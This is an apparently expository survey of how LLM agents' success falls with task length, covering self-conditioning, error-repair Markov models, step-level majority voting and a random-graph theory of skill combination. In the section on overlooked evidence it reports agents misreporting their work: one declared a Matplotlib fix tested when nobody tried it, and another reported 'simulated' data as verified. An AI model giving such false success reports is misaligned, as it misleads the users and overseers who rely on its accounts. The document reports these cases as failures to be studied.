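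The test with a correct history measures the hazard at turn 100, which is how often the model errs there when it has made no errors before. The tests with inserted errors measure how often it errs after earlier mistakes. Self-conditioning requires an earlier error, so it cannot lower the chance of a flawless run and played no part in Qwen3-32B's failure to stay flawless for 15 turns. It matters when the first error is not fatal, for instance when the agent can still repair it or when a user can tolerate a few mistakes in a long report but not hundreds. It could also matter if small, harmless flaws, such as clumsy but working code, make a fatal error more likely later. The running-total task can't test this because every answer is either right or wrong.

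Reasoning models did not show the effect. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all correct or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right, which may weaken its tendency to continue whatever came before. The experiment also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasoned afresh at each turn.

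Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of words whose values a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy.

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

GPT-5's result corresponds to an error rate of about 0.01% per step. If that rate stayed constant, its 50% horizon would be about 6,800 steps, but Hou and colleagues found that GPT-5's errors per letter rose with length on their task, so the actual horizon may be much shorter. Addition is also an unusually easy test of long sequences, because a model can in principle add many numbers in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of small matrices, which are harder to compute in parallel, and again found that thinking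 helped greatly.

Self-conditioning is harder to identify in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read another group's notes on failed agent runs and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, resembled self-conditioning. The figure was 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to try, so the true shares are probably lower.

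Thinking models may avoid self-conditioning and still have a rising hazard. Hou and colleagues' results for GPT-5 and the indirect evidence from METR's repeated runs are both compatible with a rising hazard. Developers have since released stronger models than any in these experiments, so the size of either effect may have changed.

### Falling step accuracy in agents

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine mostly older, non-thinking models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B. In the longer runs, average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. Mittal concludes that the hazard rises. But these averages appear to include steps taken after an agent's first error, and Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered from one. If so, step accuracy would fall even under a constant hazard, as in the example of the agent that gets 20%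 of steps wrong after its first mistake.

The first error tended to come about a third of the way through a run, which doesn't suggest a rising hazard either. If about 12% of runs were flawless, a constant hazard would put the average first error there, while a strongly rising hazard would put it later.

Mittal's data on whole tasks are mixed. An exponential decline in success with task length fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but it was compared only with a straight line and a sudden threshold, not with a gradually rising hazard. The strongest models' success rates did drop abruptly on one task, in which an agent follows a chain of links and must inspect each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with eight links and 13% with sixteen, where a constant hazard predicts 76%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, against a prediction of 45%. The success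 rates are all close to multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 runs in each condition.

Mittal's projections for other benchmarks do not follow from the multiplication rule. From an average step reliability of 0.61, Mittal projects 42% success on tasks of 8 steps and 24% on tasks of 100. But 0.61 to the power of 8 is only 2%. Averaging predictions across many models and tasks, some with almost perfect step reliability, could give figures like these. If so, they apply to that mixture and are a poor guide to any one agent's success.

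Developers often trim an agent's history to save money. Mittal gave models the same operations with either the full history or a shortened one that carried forward the current state. Success fell faster as tasks got longer when the history was shortened. Sinha and colleagues found the opposite on their running-total task, where keeping only the most recent turns improved accuracy. The results may differ because the tasks require different information from the history. A running total needs only the last answer, so trimming removes old mistakes and loses nothing useful. Mittal suggests that trimming on the other tasks removed some of the agents' own reasoning that they still needed.

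## Noticing, repairing and outvoting errors

The multiplication rule treats a run as lost at its first error, but an agent that notices an error may be able to repair it. Wang and colleagues model this with three states. A run is clean if it has no uncorrected errors, contaminated if it has any, and failed once the damage is beyond repair. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run is repaired with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

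### How repair lowers the failure rate

Every error ends in either repair or failure, and the share that ends in failure is b/(r + b). If errors are rare, the run is clean nearly all the time, so new errors arrive at a rate of about q per step. The long-run hazard h, the chance of failing at the next step, is therefore

h ≈ qb / (r + b)

To get the exact value, let C and X be the probabilities that a run is clean or contaminated. After the first dozen or so steps, both shrink by the same factor, 1 − h, at every step:

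(1 − h)C = (1 − q)C + rX

(1 − h)X = qC + (1 − r − b)X

Eliminating C and X gives

h² − (q + r + b)h + qb = 0

and h is the smaller root. Because h² is tiny, h is close to qb/(q + r + b), which is nearly the simple formula when q is much smaller than r + b.

Wang and colleagues give an example with q = 0.03 and b = 0.05. Raising r from 0.20 to 0.45 then halves the approximate hazard from 0.006 to 0.003 and doubles the half-life from about 116 steps to 231. The table gives the exact values.

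| Repair probability r | Long-run hazard per step | Half-life in steps | Runs that are clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 23 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 1.3% | 54 | 23% |
| 0.20 | 0.55% | 127 | 53% |
| 0.45 | 0.28% | 243 | 71% |

All four agents make an error on 3% of clean steps, so they would score about the same on a test of single steps. Yet one of them finishes a 100-step task without an uncorrected error 15 times as often as another. Success on long tasks can therefore rise greatly without any gain in step reliability, and the first improvements in repair help the most.

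In this model, even an agent that repairs every error that has not yet become fatal (r = 0.95) has a half-life of only about 475 steps, because some errors cause failure before it can act. Success still falls exponentially with task length, so a constant repair rate cannot explain why people's success falls more slowly than exponentially. Self-conditioning would reduce success further by lowering r or raising b as errors accumulate.

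### Adding a finish line

The three-state model has no point at which the task is done. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, use a more general model, an absorbing Markov chain. This is a process that moves between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, until it reaches a state it cannot leave, here success or failure. Their program sorts the recorded steps of many runs into states such as planning, calling a tool or retrying, and counts how often agents move from each state to each of the others.

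Let Q be the table of probabilities of moving between the ordinary states, and R the list of probabilities of going straight from each of them to success. The probability of eventual success from each state is then

(I − Q)⁻¹ R

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse gives the expected number of visits to each state before the run ends.

The formula becomes simple for the three-state model. If a clean run also has a probability m of finishing at each step, the probability of success is

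m / (m + qb/(r + b))

With m = 0.01 and the same q and b, raising r from 0.20 to 0.45 increases success from 63% to 77%. Developers could use this kind of calculation to estimate how much a better recovery tool would help before paying for a full round of testing.

The estimate relies on the assumption that the past doesn't matter once the current state is known. An agent that performs worse after its third error than after its first would violate this assumption, unless the states recorded the number of errors. Tran-Truong and Le therefore compare each fitted chain with one in which the next state depends on the last two. In 15 sets of simulated runs with that dependence, the comparison rejected the simpler chain every time. A test based only on how long successful runs took failed to detect the dependence in any of the 15 sets.

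On simulated runs not used for fitting, the predicted chance of success by a given step was within 5.3 percentage points of the observed chance. The method has not yet been tested on recorded runs from SWE-bench or τ-bench, so it is unknown how well real agents fit the assumption. Repair is also hard to estimate because agents spend few steps on it. In one example chain, the 95% interval for the chance of going straight from a retry to success runs from 0.4% to 9.2%.

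### Evidence that agents overlook

An agent can repair an error only if something reveals it. Wang and colleagues examined two collections of failed runs. In the larger one, the median gap between the first fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run.

The agents usually had enough information to notice sooner. In 68 of the 95 failed runs, some observation or message contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 32 of those, that evidence was already available when the error arose. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 they received it but never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent whose job was to check results noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified.

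A check can itself fail. In one run, agents were working on a bug in Matplotlib, a program for drawing graphs, that made a slider block input to other controls. The testing agent wrote a script that opened a window for someone to try the slider by hand, but nobody did. The agent still reported that the problem was solved, adding that the output it had given was "just an example". The planning agent then declared the fix tested and ended the task.

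Noticing a problem was not enough to fix it either. In 29 runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, and in 34, agents responded to one, usually with a new plan or another attempt. No response removed the error completely, and only four removed part of it. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form.

These counts cannot give a value for r, because the sample contains only failures and so excludes any run in which the agent corrected its error and succeeded. The sample does include a few repairs. In 11 runs, the first fault came after the step that human annotators had marked as decisive. In most of these, the agents had repaired the error at the marked step and then failed because of a different one.

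### Measured recovery rates

The most direct figures on recovery are now dated. Wang and colleagues take them from the 2024 SWE-agent paper by Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, who ran this software-repair harness with OpenAI's GPT-4. The agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. If the second figure refers to the first failure, about 22% of first attempts failed. In the three-state model, 57.2% corresponds to r/(r + b), so the agent recovered from a failed edit about 1.3 times as often as it failed to recover.

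This doesn't show that failing made the agent worse, because difficult edits are more likely to fail both the first time and later. Wang and colleagues cite a better-controlled comparison of repeated runs by the same model on the same task. After a tool call departed from the usual successful path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too.

Newer tests measure how often agents notice errors. *CUA-Recovery* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) started computer-operating agents from 2,250 desktop states that each contained a known error, and the best recognition rate was 44%. Kraishan (2026) inserted faults into the tools that agents used. The agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. Neither figure measures r, which also depends on whether the agent can fix what it notices and how many steps that takes. But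 the second test suggests that r differs greatly between kinds of error, which a single average would hide.

Telling a model to check its own work has had mixed results. On their running-total task, Sinha and colleagues asked models to recheck the previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. Google's Gemma 3 models, writing out their reasoning, became more accurate in the early turns, but the checking used up their context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without outside evidence, such as a test result.

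### Voting on every step

Redundancy can correct an error without anyone noticing it. John von Neumann set out the idea for computers in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). The machine has several copies of each part and passes on the majority output. If three copies each make errors independently 1% of the time, the majority is wrong 0.03% of the time. The parts that count the votes can fail too, which limits the reliability of the whole machine.

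In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied redundancy to language models. Their system samples the same step from a model repeatedly until one answer leads every other by k votes, then moves to the next step.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and each vote is independently correct with probability p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k votes ahead, and reverse every vote in it. The reversed sequence ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. The original has k more correct votes than wrong ones, and the reversed one has k more wrong votes than correct ones, so the original is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. This holds for every such pair, and one answer eventually wins, so the probability that the wrong answer wins is

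1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k) ≈ ((1 − p)/p)^k

The approximation is good when p is well above one half. The average number of votes needed is about k/(2p − 1). At p = 0.99, the results are as follows.

| Lead required (k) | Average votes per step | Error rate per step | Success on a million steps | 50% horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 | 1% | effectively 0 | 69 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 0.01% | effectively 0 | 6,800 |
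| 3 | 3.06 | 0.0001% | 36% | 670,000 |
| 4 | 4.08 | 0.000001% | 99% | 67 million |

Raising the required lead, k, by one adds about one vote per step and makes the horizon 99 times as long, so k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Without voting, keeping the same success rate over a longer horizon requires a proportionally lower error rate from the model.

The system has to vote often. If each vote covered a block of 1,000 steps, only 0.004% of attempts at a block would be entirely correct, and the system would need a great many attempts before enough of them agreed. Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that voting on such blocks would take more than 11,000 times as much computation as voting on each step, for a 90% chance of completing a million steps.

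### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. On each call, the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, because they expected it to be the cheapest of the commercial models they compared. It made an error on roughly one step in a thousand. With a required lead of three votes, the system completed the puzzle without an error.

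Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program of a few lines can also solve the puzzle. They used the puzzle to test whether voting works over a very long sequence of steps. Because they supplied the strategy, they did not test the harder problem of deciding what the steps should be.

The votes were not fully independent. If every step had been equally difficult, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two steps at most. Both were wrong far more often when the system accepted long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. The system therefore discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted and asked the model again, which removed some of the shared errors.

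One step still needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers, the model took the first number in a peg's list as the top disk, when it should have taken the last. The correct answer won because it was more likely than either of the two wrong ones.

Voting fails when the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one. If the model gets a step right only 40% of the time and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise, the correct answer wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and 16% with k = 4, so extra votes make the result worse. If one step in 100,000 were like this, a million-step task would contain about ten of them and almost certainly fail. Adding votes, like retrying, does not help if the model lacks the skill a step requires. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question between votes or using different models, so that the votes are less likely to share an error.

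The method also needs someone to split the task into steps that the model usually gets right. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had models propose how to split the task and vote on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every test multiplication of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Multiplication has a single correct answer and well-known ways to split it into steps, so these results are weak evidence about open-ended work.

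Sinha and colleagues found that, on the running-total task, majority voting only slightly increased the number of additions that models could do in one turn, and combining several answers helped less than using a larger model. One likely reason is that a model does all the additions in a turn before it answers, so an early slip affects the total before the vote. But the correct total could still have been the most common answer if the wrong totals had differed from one another. The small gain may therefore also mean that the answers shared errors, or that accuracy fell sharply as the number of additions grew.

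### Work that allows checking and undoing

In software repair, errors made along the way are easier to fix than to outvote. Tests reveal many of them, and an agent can undo a bad edit. However, two correct patches seldom match word for word, so counting votes requires another program or model to judge whether they do the same thing, and that judgment can be wrong. Voting is easier when each step has a short, definite answer, as in copying figures from invoices or sorting records into fixed categories.

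Returning to an earlier version helps only if the agent then does something different. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the first fault would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it. They judged that an independent checker reading the evidence the agent had ignored could have caught the error in 70 runs, but they did not rerun the tasks with such a checker.

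An agent can reset a test database, but some actions, such as sending a message, cannot be undone. Retrying can also cause harm if the first attempt worked but its confirmation was lost. Wang and colleagues cite *UndoBench* (2026), in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In another test they cite, giving every request a unique key, which let the receiving service recognise repeats, cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

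## A random-graph theory of combining skills

Breaking a task into steps does not explain how a model can handle combinations of skills that were absent from its training data. There are more than 10^27 ways to choose eight skills from 10,000, and no training set could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) proposed an explanation without addressing what happens inside a model during training. They started from the measured fall in loss as models grow and worked out what it implies for single skills and for skill tuples.

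### Skills, texts and questions

Arora and Goyal represent language as a graph with skills on one side and pieces of text on the other. Each text is between a paragraph and a few pages long and is linked to the skills a reader needs to understand it. They give an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader must know how pronouns work, understand "because", and know something about councils and demonstrations.

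In the simplest version, every text needs exactly k skills, drawn independently at random. The skills only have to be far fewer than the possible texts, and nobody has to list them.

Multiple-choice questions test whether the model has understood a text. For Winograd's sentence, the question could be whether the councilmen or the demonstrators feared violence. A model that gives each option a probability of one half has a loss of ln(2), or 0.69. A person is certain of the answer, so all of this loss reflects a failure to understand.

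Ordinary prediction loss is different because part of it is unavoidable. Writers often have several good choices for the next word, so even a perfect model could not predict every word. Excess loss is the part above this floor. Arora and Goyal use the Chinchilla scaling law, which gives the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens as

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The floor is 1.61, and the other two terms are the excess. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the total loss is 1.86, of which 0.25 is excess. If parameters and tokens both grow tenfold, the total falls by only 7%, to 1.73, but the excess halves. Arora and Goyal argue that this is why a tiny change in loss can come with a large change in what a model can do.

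Their central assumption is that a model's average loss on the questions closely tracks its excess loss. They then define competence on a skill as the model's accuracy over all the texts that need it. An error on a text that needs five skills counts against all five, even if only one caused the error. This can understate the model's competence on the other skills, but the theory doesn't have to define what combining skills involves.

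### How far errors can concentrate

Arora and Goyal count a text as failed if the model's total loss on its questions is at least one half. If the average loss per text is δ, the share θ of texts that fail is at most 2δ.

If the model fails 10% of texts and all skills are equally common, its average error rate across skills is about 10%, because each failed text counts against exactly k skills. The error rate on any particular skill may be different, since the failed texts could be any 10% of the total. For example, if every text needed only one skill, the model could fail every text for 10% of the skills and succeed at everything else.

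Combining skills at random limits how much a model's errors can concentrate on a few skills. Suppose each text needs eight randomly drawn skills, and the model fails every text that needs a "bad" skill. If 1.3% of skills are bad, about 10% of texts need at least one of them. So a model that fails 10% of texts can fail completely on at most about 1.3% of skills, because each failure also counts against the other seven skills in the text.

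The main theorem extends this reasoning to partial failure. It guarantees that at least a share 1 − α of skills have an error rate of at most βθ, whichever texts the model fails, if

kθ × [βα log(β) + (1 − βα) log((1 − βα)/(1 − α))] > H(θ)

Here α is the share of skills that the guarantee leaves out, and the other skills may have error rates up to β times the average. H(x) = −x log(x) − (1 − x) log(1 − x) is the binary entropy, with logarithms to base 2, which measures how many ways there are to choose a share x of a large collection.

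The right side of the inequality comes from the number of possible sets of failed texts, which is about 2^(H(θ)M) for M texts. The left side measures how unlikely it is that a given set has too many links to the same skills. The failed texts have kθM links to skills. If the links fall at random, any chosen fraction α of the skills should receive about a fraction α of them, and the probability that it receives β times as many shrinks exponentially with the number of links. When the left side is larger, this probability is so small that almost certainly none of the possible sets has its links that concentrated.

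For example, suppose the model fails 10% of texts and each text needs eight skills. The theorem guarantees that at least 80% of skills have an error rate of at most 31%. This limit is 40% with four skills per text and 24% with sixteen. Using only the average error rate, the limit would be 50%, because at most a fifth of skills can have more than five times the average.

Arora and Goyal infer that complex text, such as college reading, should teach skills better than primary-school text at the same loss. The equal-loss condition matters because text that needs more skills is probably harder to predict. They knew of no study that had measured scaling laws separately for the two kinds of text.

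### From single skills to skill tuples

Arora and Goyal extend the theorem to tuples by joining k′ randomly chosen texts into one longer text, which counts as failed if the model fails any part of it. The share of joined texts that fail is then at most k′θ.

A joined text needs k′ × k random skills, which one can group into k random tuples of k′ skills each. If each tuple counts as one composite skill, the joined text needs k composite skills, just as an original text needed k ordinary ones. The theorem therefore applies again with k′θ in place of θ. If the loss falls to 1/k′ of its earlier value, k′θ equals the old θ, and tuples of k′ skills get the same guarantee that single skills had before.

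Excess loss halves each time parameters and data both grow tenfold, so the size of the tuples doubles. The table shows the result for texts that need eight skills. Each entry is the highest error rate the theorem allows on at least 80% of the skills or tuples, with tuples measured on joined texts.

| Parameters and data | Failed texts | Single skills | Pairs | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
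| Starting point | 10% | 31% | 56% | 98% |
| 10 times as much of each | 5% | 16% | 31% | 56% |
| 100 times as much of each | 2.5% | 9% | 16% | 31% |

The 31% limit moves from single skills to pairs and then to sets of four. Summaries of this result often mention only one kind of growth. *Skill Neologisms* (2026), which builds on the same framework, attributes it to a tenfold increase in parameters, as do Arora and Goyal in one passage. But in the formula above, increasing parameters tenfold without adding data would cut the 70-billion-parameter model's excess loss by only 18%. Increasing both parameters and data tenfold takes about a hundred times the training compute.

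### Combinations missing from the training data

Arora and Goyal illustrate the result with 10,000 skills and a model that is competent on single skills after training on 10 billion tokens, roughly the amount used for models of GPT-2's generation. A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens, three tenfold increases later, should be competent on most 8-tuples of skills.

The model can't have seen most of these sets of eight skills in training. Even if each of the 10 trillion tokens began a new text that needed 16 skills, the training data would contain fewer than one in 10 billion of the possible sets. Arora and Goyal call this "slingshot generalization" because the model seems to learn far more than its examples should allow. They offer it as an answer to the view that language models are "stochastic parrots" that only repeat or recombine what they have read.

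The argument for generalization depends on the number of skills and how many are combined. Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft Research, told Quanta Magazine that a model able to combine four of a thousand skills must be generalizing. There are about 41 billion different sets of four. The magazine gave the number as a trillion, which counts every order of the same four skills separately. If a 10-trillion-token training set consists of 500-token texts that each need eight random skills, sets of four appear in it about 1.4 trillion times, an average of 34 times per possible set, so the model would have seen nearly all of them. The argument is much stronger with 10,000 skills and sets of eight.

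### The multiplication rule again

A joined text is a multi-step task in which each original text is a step. If the model fails a share θ of texts independently, the multiplication rule gives it a success rate of (1 − θ)^k′ on joined texts. The tuple argument uses 1 − k′θ, which is nearly the same when k′θ is small. With ten texts and a 1% failure rate, the two formulas give 90.4% and 90%. At a 5% failure rate, they give 60% and 50%. The second formula is always lower because it allows for the worst case, in which no two failures fall in the same joined text, so it is a valid lower bound whether or not the errors are independent.

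In both formulas, the number of parts a model can manage at a fixed success rate is inversely proportional to its error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles both the size of the tuples and the 50% horizon. If errors fall only as fast as excess loss, each doubling of either takes 90 to 100 times the compute, so going from single skills to tuples of eight, which is three doublings, takes nearly a million times as much.

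The theory therefore does not predict a sudden jump. Arora and Goyal note that performance on most tasks improves gradually as models grow, and that "slow emergence" would be a more accurate term. In the table, the error limit for pairs falls from 56% to 31% to 16%, with no threshold at which pairs become possible. An all-or-nothing test of many skills could still show a steep rise, for the same reasons that a test of many steps can.

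Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, criticise Arora and Goyal's theory for assuming the Chinchilla scaling law instead of explaining it, and for having no phase transition, meaning an abrupt change at a critical point. Their own model, like the one in *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024), connects skills that occur together and does have a phase transition. Arora and Goyal's main contribution is to the other puzzle, how models could handle combinations of skills they have never seen.

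### Whether texts combine skills at random

Much of that explanation comes from the assumption that texts combine skills at random. If every text needs a random set of eight skills, nearly every new text needs a set that the model has never seen. A model that succeeds on 90% of new texts therefore succeeds, on average, on 90% of unseen sets of eight. This follows without joining texts or counting graphs, though the theorem adds a limit on how unevenly the errors can be distributed.

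If real texts mostly repeat familiar combinations, a model could reach the same loss without handling new ones. In the extreme case, skills come in fixed groups of eight that always appear together. The model could then fail on every text that uses a group from some 10% of the groups, as if each text needed only one skill.

Skills appear to cluster. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* that complex skills build on simpler ones, that some skills often occur together, and that most complex combinations are rare. They cite earlier work for these claims rather than measuring them in training text. To test a related idea, they grouped skills by how often they occurred together and used the groups to choose combinations for 4,000 training examples. On WildBench, a test of complex instructions, an 8-billion-parameter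 Llama 3 model scored 36.3 after this training and 30.8 after training on randomly paired skills. The guided method also did better in most of their other comparisons. Random pairs can make incoherent exercises, which suggests that they differ from the combinations people write about.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* that models acquire skills in a consistent order. They tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 small tasks during training. Some tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and others chained simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". Models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order even when trained on different data, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. In 54 of 76 cases, they reached that accuracy on the combined task no earlier than on its components.

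This order fits the expectation that combinations are harder than single skills, but it also suggests that skills depend on one another. Liu and colleagues could predict how a model would learn a combined task by using data from tasks with similar internal representations. When they used only simple tasks, the predictions were less accurate for every model, by an average of 13.5 percentage points. They conclude that combined tasks share something that their components don't capture. Part of the drop in accuracy could be due to having fewer similar tasks to predict from.

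### Whether joined texts test combination

Joining texts also leaves open whether the model combines skills. Suppose one text needs a sense of irony and another needs division. If the model answers the questions on both, this counts as a success on the pair in the proof, although no question required irony and division together. A single text that needs both may be harder. Arora helped design a test of such combinations, presented in *Skill-Mix* (2023). *Skill-Mix* acknowledges that the theory did not have to specify what combining skills means.

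This gap can be large. In the experiments on chained problems, one small model solved only about half as many two-problem chains as the multiplication rule predicts. A model can therefore succeed on two separate texts and still fail on a task that links them. The result does not refute the theorem, because the theory concerns texts like those in the model's training data, and the chains were in a format new to the model.

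### Whether loss determines the answers

The theory also requires errors on the questions to fall in proportion to excess loss. Several results support a close link between loss and performance. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plotted average accuracy on five benchmarks against loss and found that models of different sizes, trained with different ways of expanding limited data, fell on a single curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a "perplexity-capability correspondence", in which models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data. The paper takes this correspondence from earlier experiments and assumes it in its own.

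Individual tasks are less regular. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got worse or jumped. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training sets looked better. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differed only in weight decay, a training setting that discourages large parameters. After further training on reasoning tasks, models with lower initial loss usually did better, but some did worse. This is weaker evidence against the theory because the theory does not cover further training.

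The tuple argument requires errors to halve when excess loss halves. Even a perfect correspondence between loss and ability would not guarantee this, because the correspondence could take any shape. Arora and Goyal prove a weaker link. Wherever the excess loss on the next word is x, they can construct a question about which of two lists contains that word, and the model gets it wrong with probability at most √(2x). Halving the excess loss lowers this limit by only 29%. If actual errors fell that slowly, doubling the size of the tuples would take two tenfold increases in parameters and data instead of one.

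The assumption is hard to test directly. Measuring excess loss requires knowing how unpredictable the text is to people, which can't be determined from the text alone. Arora and Goyal also allow the questions to be tailored to the model, so a poor result on a fixed benchmark doesn't contradict the assumption.

### One loss for every subject

A model's overall loss is an average over many subjects. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as news, mathematics and code, and their theorem applies within each. But they acknowledge that they cannot predict how fast the loss falls in any one cluster. If mathematics accounts for 2% of the excess loss, a 51% reduction everywhere else would halve the total without any progress in mathematics.

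Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, found that subjects do respond differently to scale. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine levels of compute and tested them on factual questions and programming. For the same compute, extra parameters helped more with factual questions, and extra data helped more with programming. At the smallest level of compute, where they also varied the mix of training data, this difference remained after they accounted for how much of the data was relevant to each skill. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code. A tenfold increase in both parameters and data could therefore help one subject much more than another.

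*LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports that the excess loss on one dataset (its loss above the floor) is roughly proportional to a power of the excess loss on another, and that the training data largely determine this relation. The simple doubling of tuple size holds in a subject only if the exponent is 1. If the exponent were 0.5, halving the overall excess loss would reduce the excess loss in that subject by 29%.

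### What the guarantees cover

The theorem guarantees only a minimum level of competence, so a model that does much better is still consistent with it. Arora and Goyal say that abilities may emerge faster than they calculate, because of model properties that the theory leaves out. This makes the theory hard to refute and of little use for predicting when a particular skill will appear.

The guarantees can also be empty at realistic losses. If the average loss on a text's questions equals the excess loss of 0.25 calculated earlier, the argument shows only that the model fails at most half of all texts. With eight skills per text, the limit on the error rate for 80% of skills is then above 100%. Reaching the table's starting point of 10% failed texts would take about 200 times as many parameters and 200 times as much data. This doesn't mean that such models lack the skills, because the true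 share of failed texts could be much lower than the limit. The theory is therefore more informative about how competence changes with scale than about how much competence a given model has.

When some skills are more common than others, the theorem weights each by how often texts need it, so its guarantee is weakest for rare skills. If the most common tenth of skills accounts for 80% of all use, a guarantee that covers 80% of use could leave out the other nine tenths entirely.

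The theorem also covers only text like the training text and questions about that text, not an agent that reasons at length or acts over many steps. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, extend a related graph model to reasoning, which they treat as a random search through a graph of learned skills. They calculate the success rate and compute use of strategies such as writing out a single chain of reasoning or taking a vote among several. In their model, longer reasoning can produce a new ability even after adding parameters has stopped helping.

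## Skill networks with a true threshold

Arora and Goyal's theory predicts that competence on skill tuples improves gradually as loss falls. In other theories, skills link directly to one another, and a model can combine any skills connected by a path. If such a network gains links at random, a large connected cluster begins to form at a definite number of links, so these theories predict a true threshold.

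### The giant component

Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi described this transition in 1960. Suppose someone adds links between randomly chosen pairs of n nodes. *Asymptotic properties of random monomial ideals* (2026) gives the size of the largest connected cluster at each stage. While nodes average fewer than one link each, the largest cluster contains only about log(n) nodes. When they average exactly one, it contains about n^(2/3). Above that average, the largest cluster is called the giant component and contains a fixed share of all nodes, however large the network, while all the other clusters stay tiny.

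Let c be the average number of links per node and g the share of nodes in the giant component. A node is outside the giant component only if none of its links leads there. The number of links that do lead there follows a Poisson distribution with an average of cg, so the probability of having none is exp(−cg). Therefore

g = 1 − exp(−cg)

The only solution is zero until c passes 1. Just above 1, g is about 2(c − 1).

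If a task needs m randomly chosen skills and the model can combine any skills in the giant component, the model succeeds at a rate of about g^m.

| Links per skill (c) | Skills in the giant component (g) | Success on tasks needing 2 skills | Success on tasks needing 10 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 3% | effectively 0 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 34% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 80% | 63% | 10% |
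| 3 | 94% | 88% | 54% |
| 4 | 98% | 96% | 82% |

Task success doesn't jump at the network's threshold because the chances for each skill are multiplied together. The network starts to connect at one link per skill, but success on ten-skill tasks doesn't reach 10% until there are two links per skill. Raising success from 10% to 90% then takes 2.3 times as many links. If links grow in proportion to training data, and data with the square root of compute, this increase takes about 5.4 times as much compute. The same rise in success would take 22 times as much compute for multiplied steps whose error rate halves with every doubling of compute.

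### From training texts to linked skills

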